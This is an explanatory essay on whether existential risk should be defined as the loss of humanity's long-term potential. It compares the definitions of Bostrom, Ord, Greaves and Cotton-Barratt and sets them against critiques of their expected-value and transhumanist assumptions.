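# Should existential risk be defined as the loss of humanity's long-term potential?

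## How Bostrom and Ord define existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and the philosopher Toby Ord brought it to a general readership in *The Precipice* (2020). Both define it as the risk of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have been. Human extinction is the plainest example, and people often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, but existential catastrophes can also include futures in which many people are alive.

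Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), lists some candidates for futures that would be as catastrophic as extinction even though people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilization ever returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Grouping these futures with extinction requires a standard for how bad a surviving world must be, and critics doubt that Bostrom and Ord have given one that most people could accept. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call the approach that has dominated the field "too morally unrepresentative" to rely on. The dispute matters in practice because Bostrom and Ord want the world to give existential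 risks exceptional priority, and the definition determines which risks receive it.

### Bostrom's two definitions

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. For example, car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks that, if realized, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

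"Terminal" covers more than death here. A life sentence counts as terminal because the prisoner, though alive, loses most of the chance to live the sort of life he or she aspires to. An existential catastrophe that humanity survives is the same kind of misfortune for the whole species. Whether a catastrophe is terminal depends on whether humanity can recover, so a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole.

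Most people now cite the wording in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which *Global Policy* published in 2013. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Everything dies out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so "premature" excludes extinction that comes after humanity has realized a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom counts that as an existential success. "Desirable" has larger consequences, because under the 2013 wording a civilization that developed enormously in a direction not worth having would still have lost its potential. Applying the definition therefore sometimes requires judging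 which developments are worth having, and Bostrom accepts that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion".

Bostrom also revised his grid, which classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope now covers time as well as population. Trans-generational risks affect numerous generations, and pan-generational risks affect all or almost all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A risk is existential if it is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Probability, a third variable, determines how serious a risk is but not its place in the grid. A plague that killed a third of everyone alive would be global and crushing, but it would not be existential if later generations recovered.

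### Technological maturity and the four classes

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes and defines all of them in terms of technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when it has capabilities that would bring its economic productivity and its control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". He expects such a civilization to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes, alter human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run minds. He adds in a footnote that the civilization need not actually do these things, as long as it could develop and deploy the capabilities easily and quickly if it decided to.

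Human extinction is the end of Earth-originating intelligent life before it reaches that point. An asteroid could cause it, though Bostrom suggested in a 2002 paper that the asteroid would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature. One of Bostrom's examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, perhaps with surveillance and neurochemical manipulation so effective that nobody can overthrow it. Civilization might also collapse and never recover, or repeatedly collapse and recover. Bostrom thinks a collapse would probably not be permanent by default, and that anyone who proposes a permanent one should explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

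Flawed realization means that humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably" flawed. Humanity achieves only a small part of the value that was possible, and nobody can feasibly fix this. For example, machines might replace biological intelligence and turn out to have no conscious experience. The future might then be very rich and capable, but arguably nobody would exist to enjoy the wealth.

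Subsequent ruination covers futures in which humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently, for instance because of hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes this class for completeness and thinks we can do little about it now beyond avoiding the other three classes.

Bostrom says he defines human extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment. So if people lived contentedly for a billion years but could never have reached technological maturity, their world would count as permanent stagnation however good their lives were. Bostrom treats this as a loss because mature technology could produce things of great value, such as "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". But he calls the loss enormous only "prima facie", and he adds that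 an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, though he expects it usually would be. One can therefore agree that a future belongs in one of his classes but deny that it is bad, even though the word "catastrophe" suggests that it is.

"Humanity" is also a technical term here. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, including any successors to *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason to think that what we have reason to value is limited to one biological species. In his view, if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they had become. He adds that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. This is close to transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to use technology to move beyond present human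 biology, and it is one of the passages that critics object to.

### Why the category is so broad

The argument for grouping these futures together starts from a comparison that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he says most people think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of civilization's possible history.

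Parfit's argument is strictly about extinction. It extends to futures with survivors only because it assumes that the survivors of a war that kills 99% would rebuild. Ord makes this explicit when he retells the story in *The Precipice*, where they rebuild after centuries of dark ages. If they never rebuilt, that war would also destroy most of what Parfit feared losing. The argument then covers permanent collapse too, and Bostrom extends the same reasoning to his other classes. If extinction is so bad mainly because of the future it cuts off, then anything else that permanently cuts off most of that future should be bad on a similar scale. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible for a different reason, such as the billions of violent deaths it would probably involve, has no particular reason to accept this extension.

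Bostrom then estimates the size of the loss. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. He considers this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. (With computer-based minds, his lower bound is 10^54 years of subjective experience.) He combines the figure with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

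The enormous ratio Bostrom finds between the value of preventing a catastrophe and the value of doing ordinary good comes from how he counts lives. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not its existence depends on our choices. This is how lives count under total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. Bostrom presents the assumptions as simplifications that he could relax, and he argues that other moral views also support reducing existential risk, though perhaps with less urgency.

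Bostrom draws from this a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". He does not offer it as an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends. Still, maxipok makes the definition considerably more important, because the rule treats every future that the definition doesn't count as an existential catastrophe as acceptable, and it doesn't distinguish among those futures.

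That last feature has drawn criticism even from people who share Bostrom's concern with the distant future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now; in its strong form, that they matter most. The paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that strong longtermists should reject maxipok. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. Maxipok favours accepting it anyway, because a permanent loss of 5% is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe. The example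 seems right, but it counts against using the category as the sole guide to action, and a person could accept that and keep Bostrom's definition unchanged.

### Ord's version

Ord's definition is a shorter version of Bostrom's. He defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction. He does not mention extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, extinction would itself destroy humanity's potential. The loss does not have to be total. In a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". New dark ages would be terrible, but they would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually came out of them.

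Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in. The first kind is extinction. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive but literally lose civilization, returning to life before agriculture, without writing, cities or law, on a planet too damaged for anyone to rebuild. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". His main illustration is a worldwide version of the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with indoctrination and surveillance so thorough that dissenters cannot find each other. Ord adds that other dystopias could be ones that people wanted, such as a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, or one that never recognises some key form of injustice and so perpetuates it.

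Like Bostrom, Ord includes our successors in "humanity", but only if they could fulfil the potential we have now. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he explained that "Earth-originating intelligent life" is not quite what he means. The phrase would cover another intelligent species that happened to evolve here after humans died out, and he does not want to count its future as ours. He refers instead to humanity and "our rightful heirs", who might include digital beings but not successors with very little value.

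Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, which is fair for their headline sentences. But technological maturity is not part of Ord's definition, and none of his three types refers to it. Bostrom's scheme automatically classes the contented society that can never reach maturity as a case of permanent stagnation. For Ord, it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity could have had something far better. He believes that we could, and he says that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, then irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time but may have lost most of what its life could have been. So the two philosophers would probably agree about this society, but Ord's verdict depends on a separate belief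 about how good the future could be, and a reader can reject that belief while keeping his definition.

This definition depends heavily on what "potential" means. Ord thinks of it in terms of all the futures still open to humanity, but he says he made "a deliberate choice not to define the precise way" in which those futures determine how much potential we have. Two people could therefore accept his definition and still disagree about whether a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has destroyed our potential, because one judges potential by the best future still open and the other by how things will probably go.

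## What "potential" means and whether it is the same as expected value

Hilary Greaves tests what "potential" could mean by imagining a totalitarian regime that takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe despite this small chance of escape. She examines three readings of "potential" and concludes that only expected value handles the case properly.

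### Three readings of "potential"

One reading, which Ord considers in an endnote to *The Precipice*, identifies humanity's potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, the takeover destroys none of our potential, because people might still overthrow the regime and go on to have the best future. Greaves adds that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom, in which case extinction wouldn't reduce our potential either. Counting only realistic futures requires a cut-off for how probable a future must be, and any cut-off gives odd results. With a cut-off of 1%, a regime with a 1.1% chance of falling would leave our potential intact, while one with a 0.9% chance would destroy it.

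It seems better to weight each outcome by its probability, as expected value does. Suppose that before the takeover there is an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. The expected value is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. After the takeover there is a 1% chance of escaping to the future worth 100 and a 99% chance of permanent dictatorship, worth 1, so the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The takeover removes about 97.5% of the expected value, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

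Ord also considers combining these ideas, so that our potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. This is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of "potential", since a gifted student who never studies still has potential. Greaves rejects this definition because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect people to act well. If everyone followed the best course, the dictators would step down, so the calculation would leave out the dictatorship. One could assume good behaviour only from people outside the regime, but then the definition would need a rule about whose bad behaviour to take as given.

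Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that it would be less confusing to drop the word from the official definition. Expected value works better as a replacement for the word than as an account of what people mean by it. If humanity had wonderful opportunities but would almost certainly waste them, most people would say it had great potential, even though the expected value of its future would be low.

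### Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition

Five years before *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote a paper that defined existential catastrophe without the word "potential". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines it as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The paper too starts from the example of a totalitarian regime with a slight chance of escape, and argues that Bostrom's requirement of permanent destruction gives no good answer in this case. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because we should try to avoid it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this problem arises because "potential isn't binary", since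 the takeover greatly reduces potential without eliminating it.

Under the expected-value definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, whatever comes later. If the hope of escape then disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe, because it removes most of the expected value that was left. But whether it removes most of that value depends on how bad the regime is. In the numbers above, expected value would fall from 1.99 to 1, a loss of just under half. If life under the regime were worth nothing, it would fall from 1 to 0, a total loss. Either way the second loss is about 1 unit, while the takeover removed 78. The definition measures each loss against what was left at the time, so two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in how much value they destroy.

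If humanity escapes, expected value rises from 1.99 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably an example. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", and they think we should seek these events as well as avoid catastrophes.

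Greaves shows that the aims of reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope often coincide. Suppose the future will be worth 100 if some development happens and 10 if it doesn't, and the chance of it happening is 50%. Expected value is then 55. It rises by 45 if the development happens and falls by 45, or about 82%, if the development becomes certain not to happen. Making the development more likely therefore serves both aims. But if the development were already 99% likely, expected value would be 99.1. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would add only 0.9.

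### What the expected-value reading costs

Expected value can be dominated by unlikely outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000,000 and a 99% chance of a future worth 100. Expected value is 10,000 + 99 = 10,099. Now something rules out the enormous future, so that the future worth 100 becomes certain. Expected value falls to 100, a loss of about 99%, and the event counts as an existential catastrophe. Yet the future that was always likeliest is exactly as good as before, and the people living in it might never notice that anything had gone wrong. (The best-possible-future reading gives the same verdict, since the best possible future has fallen from 1,000,000 to 100.)

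The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose an event leaves the 1% chance of the enormous future intact but turns the other 99% into extinction. Expected value falls from 10,099 to 10,000, a loss of less than 1%. If potential is expected value, an event that makes extinction 99% likely would not be an existential catastrophe, although the extinction itself would be one if it came. This is far from what most people would understand by the term, though someone who accepts expected value as a guide to choice may accept it, since on those numbers nearly all the value at stake was in the unlikely future.

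Greaves uses the expected value formula because it is orthodox in decision theory, but she says that people who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can substitute their own. A theory that gave less weight to unlikely outcomes would weaken both results. But people using different methods could agree on the probabilities and on how good each future would be, and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred.

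### Greaves's definition, clause by clause

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that "brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction" of humanity's expected value.

She measures the fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Leaving permanence aside for now, an event C qualifies if

EV(now) − EV(if C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(if humanity goes extinct now)]

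where EV is expected value and α is a large fraction, less than 1. The part in square brackets is what humanity's continued existence adds to the expected value of the world. In the takeover example extinction is worth 0, so the baseline changes nothing, and the loss is 78.01 out of 80. But suppose there are also distant aliens whose happiness is worth 1,000 whatever happens to us. Without the baseline, the takeover would reduce expected value from 1,080 to 1,001.99, a loss of only 7%. With the baseline, the aliens cancel out and the loss is again 78.01 out of 80.

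Greaves acknowledges that the baseline works only if extinction would be enormously bad. Someone who thinks humanity's future adds barely any value to the world would consider losing "a large fraction" of that value a minor matter. Greaves thinks they would need a different benchmark but leaves open what it should be.

The probabilities are evidential, meaning they reflect what the available evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. If the definition used people's actual beliefs, a bad day that made someone much more pessimistic about the future could count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask for objective probabilities instead. The chances in fundamental physics would not work, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. Greaves sees a stronger case for using the chances in our best large-scale descriptions of the world,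 such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. She still leans against them because it is unclear which level of description should supply them.

Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem because they change as evidence comes in. If a dictatorship became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known this since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower expected value any further. Greaves suggests that we can still say it *was* an existential catastrophe if we judge it by the evidence from just before it happened.

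"Brings about" is the hardest part to define. It can't mean that the event changes our probabilities as time passes, because human extinction would leave nobody with probabilities to change. Greaves's main test is a case she calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and advanced AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still rationally hopes to overthrow it. If people later discover the truth, then intuitively the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only informs them of it.

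The standard way to take account of an event is to condition on it, which means asking how probable everything else would be if we learned it had happened. This gives the wrong answer here. Suppose that, on the public's evidence, there is a 10% chance that a dictatorship is permanent, an outcome worth 1, and a 90% chance of escape to a future worth 100. The expected value is 90.1. If people then learn that the dictatorship is permanent, the expected value drops to 1, so the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe.

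Greaves therefore uses an operation called counterfactual imaging, in which we imagine that the event occurs and keep fixed whatever it doesn't cause. Discovering evidence of permanence doesn't make a dictatorship permanent, so imagining the discovery this way leaves the chance of permanence at 10% and expected value at 90.1. (Some of the imagined discoveries must then be misleading, with people finding convincing evidence of permanence although escape is still possible.) The discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe, but the original takeover still does. Greaves admits that this makes little practical difference. Even if we called the discovery a catastrophe, we would have no reason to spend resources preventing it, because staying ignorant would not make the dictatorship any less permanent.

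Greaves uses the word "permanent" to exclude a case she calls short-lived astronomical suffering. A powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century, more than we expect to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves excludes it because the cases that worry people in reality would make the whole future worse, and she wants the definition to direct attention to those. That is a reason of convenience, and if we group futures together because they are about as bad as extinction, this case should be included too.

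Greaves's discussion suggests reading the requirement to mean that the event must lower what we can expect from every later period. The takeover does this even if people eventually escape, but the sadist does not, because the prospects after 2200 are as good as they ever were. If the requirement instead meant that the loss must in fact last forever, a successful revolt would show that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's puzzle would return.

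### How much has to be lost

None of this specifies how large "a large fraction" is. Cremer and Kemp had already complained in the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* that existing definitions, including the one based on expected value, are too ambiguous for rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable a risk must be before it counts as existential. The 2024 version repeats these questions unchanged.

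Greaves argues that the severity threshold is vague because the concept is, and that a definition should preserve this vagueness. She suggests that α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. In the takeover example, if the chance of escape is p, expected value afterwards is 100p + (1 − p), or 1 + 99p. With a 50% threshold, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if p is below about 39%; with a 90% threshold, p must be below about 7%. Greaves's own case, with p at 1%, easily qualifies on either threshold, but a regime with a 20% chance of falling qualifies only on the 50% threshold. Two researchers estimating the total probability of existential catastrophe this century could therefore get different answers just because they chose different thresholds.

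The complaint about severity is fair, but they could easily fix the problem by stating a number. Using expected value also removes the need for a separate threshold for how likely the loss is to be permanent, because the calculation already includes the chance of recovery. The probability of a risk needs no threshold either, since an unlikely existential catastrophe is still an existential catastrophe. But stating a number wouldn't settle how much each future is worth, and two people who both choose 50% may disagree about that completely.

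### Whether futures divide into two groups

A vague boundary does little harm if few futures lie near it. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013 in reply to Nick Beckstead. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead argued that people who want the distant future to go well should care about any lasting change to the world's course, and that existential catastrophes are only the extreme cases. Bostrom replied that many such changes already count as existential catastrophes. But he accepted that the concept is more useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they vary continuously. One reason he gave to expect a sharp division is that many reasonably good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time.

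*Beyond Existential Risk*, a recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines this assumption in detail. It calls the assumption Dichotomy, the claim that futures cluster around a value near zero and a very high value, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move them outside those clusters. The paper rejects Bostrom's idea of convergence because, for example, a single immortal dictator could understand what is good and not care. Another possible defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit which most decent futures would nearly reach, but badness seems to have no corresponding limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously in value.

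The paper takes no position on a third defence, that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that any future without them is comparatively worthless. Even if this is true, different groups might divide up space and only some might use their share well, so the value of the whole could be almost any fraction of the maximum.

If futures do vary continuously, an action can matter in two ways. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, counting catastrophe as 0. When an action changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, the total change in expected value is

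(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the other futures better. In the earlier example of the strong world government, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, and maxipok includes only the first.

The second term might also have the most room for improvement. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the example of an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, followed by a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would also gain 80% × 2.5% = 2%. These figures are close to his own views. But improving surviving futures may be much harder than reducing the risk, so the figures don't show that it is the better project. MacAskill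 regards this difficulty as the strongest objection to his argument.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that a future that avoids catastrophe could still fall far short of what was possible, because its value may be the product of many factors. One serious flaw, such as mistreating digital minds, could then waste most of that value. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while the best feasible future is worth about 0.48.

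In this model, it matters a lot whether we measure losses against the best feasible future or against expected value. A future worth 0.034 achieves only 7% of the best feasible value, so if "potential" means the best we could have had, getting locked into that future destroys most of our potential. The same future is slightly better than average, so measured against expected value, nothing has been lost. It might also be a wonderful place to live. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future can achieve a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be far better than the world today. It would be strange to call such a future a catastrophe, which is a good reason to measure losses against expected value. But existential risk defined that way leaves out most of what MacAskill thinks we could gain.

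The yes-or-no category still has defenders. One reply to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the Forethought paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom didn't need a claim as strong as Dichotomy. It may be enough that *most* of the things we could lock in that move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Locking them in would then be an existential catastrophe, so avoiding existential catastrophe would remain good advice most of the time. The reply offers this as an intuition. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own view that single flaws can be ruinous gives it some support, but the division of space between different groups is an obvious exception.

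Another commenter defends the category on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. That seems right, but it is mainly an argument about extinction, because governments that can't agree on which values should last are unlikely to agree on which futures would be catastrophes even if humanity survived.

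## Whether the definition assumes a transhumanist and utilitarian view of the good

In *Democratising Risk* (2021, republished 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue against the potential-based definition. Calling a future with survivors a catastrophe requires ranking futures from better to worse. They say the field ranks them by transhumanist and total utilitarian standards, which few people share, and conclude that a field concerned with humanity as a whole should not define its subject by those standards. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes the charge of transhumanism more harshly in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021).

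### Why the definition has to rank futures

Cremer and Kemp write that we must "define what is morally valuable to identify what is dystopian". Bostrom agrees that a value judgment is needed. He says a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so even what counts as risky "depends on an evaluation". He could have evaluated risks by a particular decision maker's preferences, but he uses an ethical standard because he is asking what society's priorities ought to be.

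He compares existential risk to the concept of democracy. Nobody needs a value judgment to see that a black hole or a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but we may be unable to classify some other things without taking a stand on a normative question. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that a partly evaluative concept is useless for research, since political scientists manage to study democracies, but it helps less if the disputed cases are the ones that matter most.

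Some cases are clear. Bostrom expects general agreement that humanity would have failed if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities went unused. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and suggest that it would be easier to specify dystopias that most moral views reject than to agree on humanity's potential. The dispute is about futures that many reasonable people would welcome.

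### A good society that lasts a billion years

The main example in *Democratising Risk* is a world where people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. In Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom calls the other classes of existential risk "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, though he doesn't say they are exactly equal. He had seen this consequence in 2002, when he wrote that, under his definition, our chances of avoiding existential risks without technology would be "nil".

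Whether the society is an existential catastrophe depends on which part of Bostrom's 2013 paper we apply. His general definition refers to "desirable" development, so we would have to decide how much of what is desirable the society achieves. Under his "purely descriptive" definition of permanent stagnation, all that matters is whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. His grid requires crushing severity, which nobody in this society suffers unless we compare their lives with the lives they might have had. He also calls any extinction before technological maturity premature, so the society's end would count as an existential catastrophe even if it came after a billion good years, when the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

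These tests give the same answer if we count lives as a total utilitarian does. With a billion people, the society would have the 10^18 years of life in Bostrom's most conservative estimate. He thinks biological humans spread across the reachable universe could have at least 10^34, so the society would achieve at most 10^-16 of the possible total. If we instead judge a future by the average quality of its lives, and lives in the settled universe would be twice as good, the society would achieve half of what was possible. The 10^34 figure leaves out posthumans and minds that run on computers, so we can conclude that the society falls far short of what was possible just by adding up lives, without any transhumanist premise.

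Cremer and Kemp go further and say that, under Bostrom's typology, anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" is failure. This overstates his definition. A technologically mature civilization need not use all its capabilities, and Bostrom counts realizing a "reasonably large part" of humanity's potential as success. But he also wants humanity to eventually acquire most of the resources it could ever reach in space and use them almost as well as possible. By that standard, a mature civilization that chose to stay on one planet would waste nearly all its potential. Cremer and Kemp are therefore much closer to the truth about which futures he would consider successes than about the wording of his definition.

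### Whether Bostrom's case needs these premises

Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind the definition the techno-utopian approach. It combines three claims: a future with the most advanced technology could contain enormous value, especially in posthuman lives; losing this value would be an existential catastrophe; and we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that loss. They describe it as an ideal type, so they don't claim that every researcher accepts all of it.

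In the Current Affairs essay, Torres says that "our potential" involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonising the universe and filling it with simulated people. Productivity and control over nature are part of Bostrom's definition of technological maturity, and his larger estimates of what we could lose include simulated people. But Bostrom's 2013 paper doesn't require anyone to replace humanity. He claims that permanently ruling out changes to human biology might be an existential catastrophe, which is a transhumanist view but a weaker one than Torres describes.

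Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticises Torres for treating people who accept one idea from a group of related ideologies as if they accepted them all. (TESCREAL is an acronym for the group, which includes transhumanism and longtermism.) An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. This criticism is fair, but the definition itself could still depend on transhumanism, since people can adopt a definition without noticing its assumptions.

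Bostrom argues for technological maturity without assuming that we know what is good. He says we may be confused about value and unable even to imagine the best outcomes. Even if a reliable genie offered us any future we wanted, and we all agreed on one, he thinks we might choose a terrible future by mistake. He concludes that we should keep our options open and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable. He hopes humanity will reach a state with much more knowledge, better judgment and coordination, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. He includes technology because it would give later people more options.

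This is a good reason to worry about the billion-year society if its people can never change course, because they could not switch if they discovered that something else was better. It is a weaker reason if they could develop further but keep deciding not to. Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation covers both cases, unless the people could develop the missing technology easily and quickly.

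Moral uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about changing human nature. Bostrom says we can count an outcome as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad, even if it would not in fact be bad. He accepts that people will disagree about how to evaluate fundamental changes to human nature. Someone who reasonably suspects that such changes would destroy what matters most in human life can therefore call them an existential risk under his rule.

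Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual methods of weighing moral views under uncertainty tend to favour total utilitarianism once we assume large future populations. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a view on which the billion-year society and a settled universe are each worth 1, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, on which the society is worth 1 and the settled universe 10^16. The expected value of the settled universe is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10^16, or about 10^14, while that of the society is still 1. This calculation makes the controversial assumption that both views' values can be measured on one scale. But for anyone who accepts the method, the appeal to moral uncertainty leads back to roughly the ranking that the critics reject.

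Bostrom also argues that people who are not utilitarians have reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, science, philosophy, the arts, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. Extinction would end this project, but people in the billion-year society could live in justice and peace, keep their artistic traditions going and raise children for millions of generations, although their science might suffer. Adams also values continuity with the past, which a sudden change to posthuman life could break. Adams's view clearly supports preventing extinction but gives much less support to Bostrom's verdict on this society.

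Cremer and Kemp similarly argue that other moral theories give people good reasons to care about extinction, but not necessarily to accept strong longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born.

### Ord's long reflection

Ord's definition avoids many of these problems because it doesn't mention technological maturity and leaves open what humanity's potential is. He proposes first reducing existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then holding a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp accept that his definition is more neutral than Bostrom's, at least in theory.

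They object that Ord's plan has the order wrong. We can't tell whether our potential is secure until we know what it is, and on his plan we won't know that until after the Long Reflection. They also consider the reply that we can identify some threats without a full account of our potential. An asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options, so people can agree to prevent one while disagreeing about what to do with the future.

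That reply works for extinction, and probably for futures that would leave everyone miserable. It doesn't work for a permanent ban on a powerful technology, which a transhumanist might see as destroying our potential and someone else as protecting it. If people have to decide on such a ban before the Long Reflection, they have to choose between those views. Ord has already taken a side, because he includes a world where we "completely renounce further technological progress" among the dystopias he thinks people might want.

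A temporary ban would not count as an existential catastrophe, because the definition covers only permanent losses. People could suspend a technology for centuries and hold the Long Reflection in the meantime. Even Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for recommending research on aligned AI (AI that acts in line with human values) instead of delaying or stopping AI development, but that recommendation doesn't follow from Ord's definition.

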